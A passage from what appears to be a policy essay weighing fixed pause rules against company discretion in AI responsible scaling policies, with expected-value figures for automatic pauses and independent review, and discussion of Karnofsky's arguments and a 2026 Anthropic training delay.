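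A short first response would reduce the damage. On the figures above, going straight to the full halt gains only about 0.8 on average. If the sign instead triggered a brief automatic pause, with a loss of 2, followed by a review that identified half of the false alarms, the average gain would rise to about 10.5. The gain would still be about 6 if the review also wrongly ended a fifth of the pauses where a takeoff was coming.

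Having reviewers decide when a pause ends works only if they have no stake in the result. If the company can end its own pause, it faces the same pressure that made the rule necessary. The rule could also keep the pause in place unless the reviewers publish a reason to end it, so that a divided panel couldn't end it by failing to decide.

### The case for discretion

Karnofsky argues for flexibility mainly because people are bad at choosing rules for a technology that changes so fast. His example in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is Anthropic's own security work. Under the old policy, the company put a lot of effort into stopping thieves from copying models, and he worries that this may have led it to neglect many small, dull improvements that would have protected it more generally. He also says staff disagreed about what the security standard required. When people think a rule they have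 to follow is unreasonable, they may meet its wording but ignore its purpose, and come to resent safety work in general.

He would rather get the most safety for a given commercial loss. A company can do that only if it can drop an expensive protection that achieves little. This is a good argument against detailed rules about methods, such as which security tool to use, because better methods keep appearing. It is a weaker argument against fixing who decides, how soon they must decide and what they must publish, since these depend much less on the technology.

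Discretion doesn't always lead to inaction, either. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks, though no clear promise in its policy seems to have forced it to. But the delay was short and investors welcomed it, so it is little evidence of what a company would do if the safe choice were to stop for a year while its rivals carried on.
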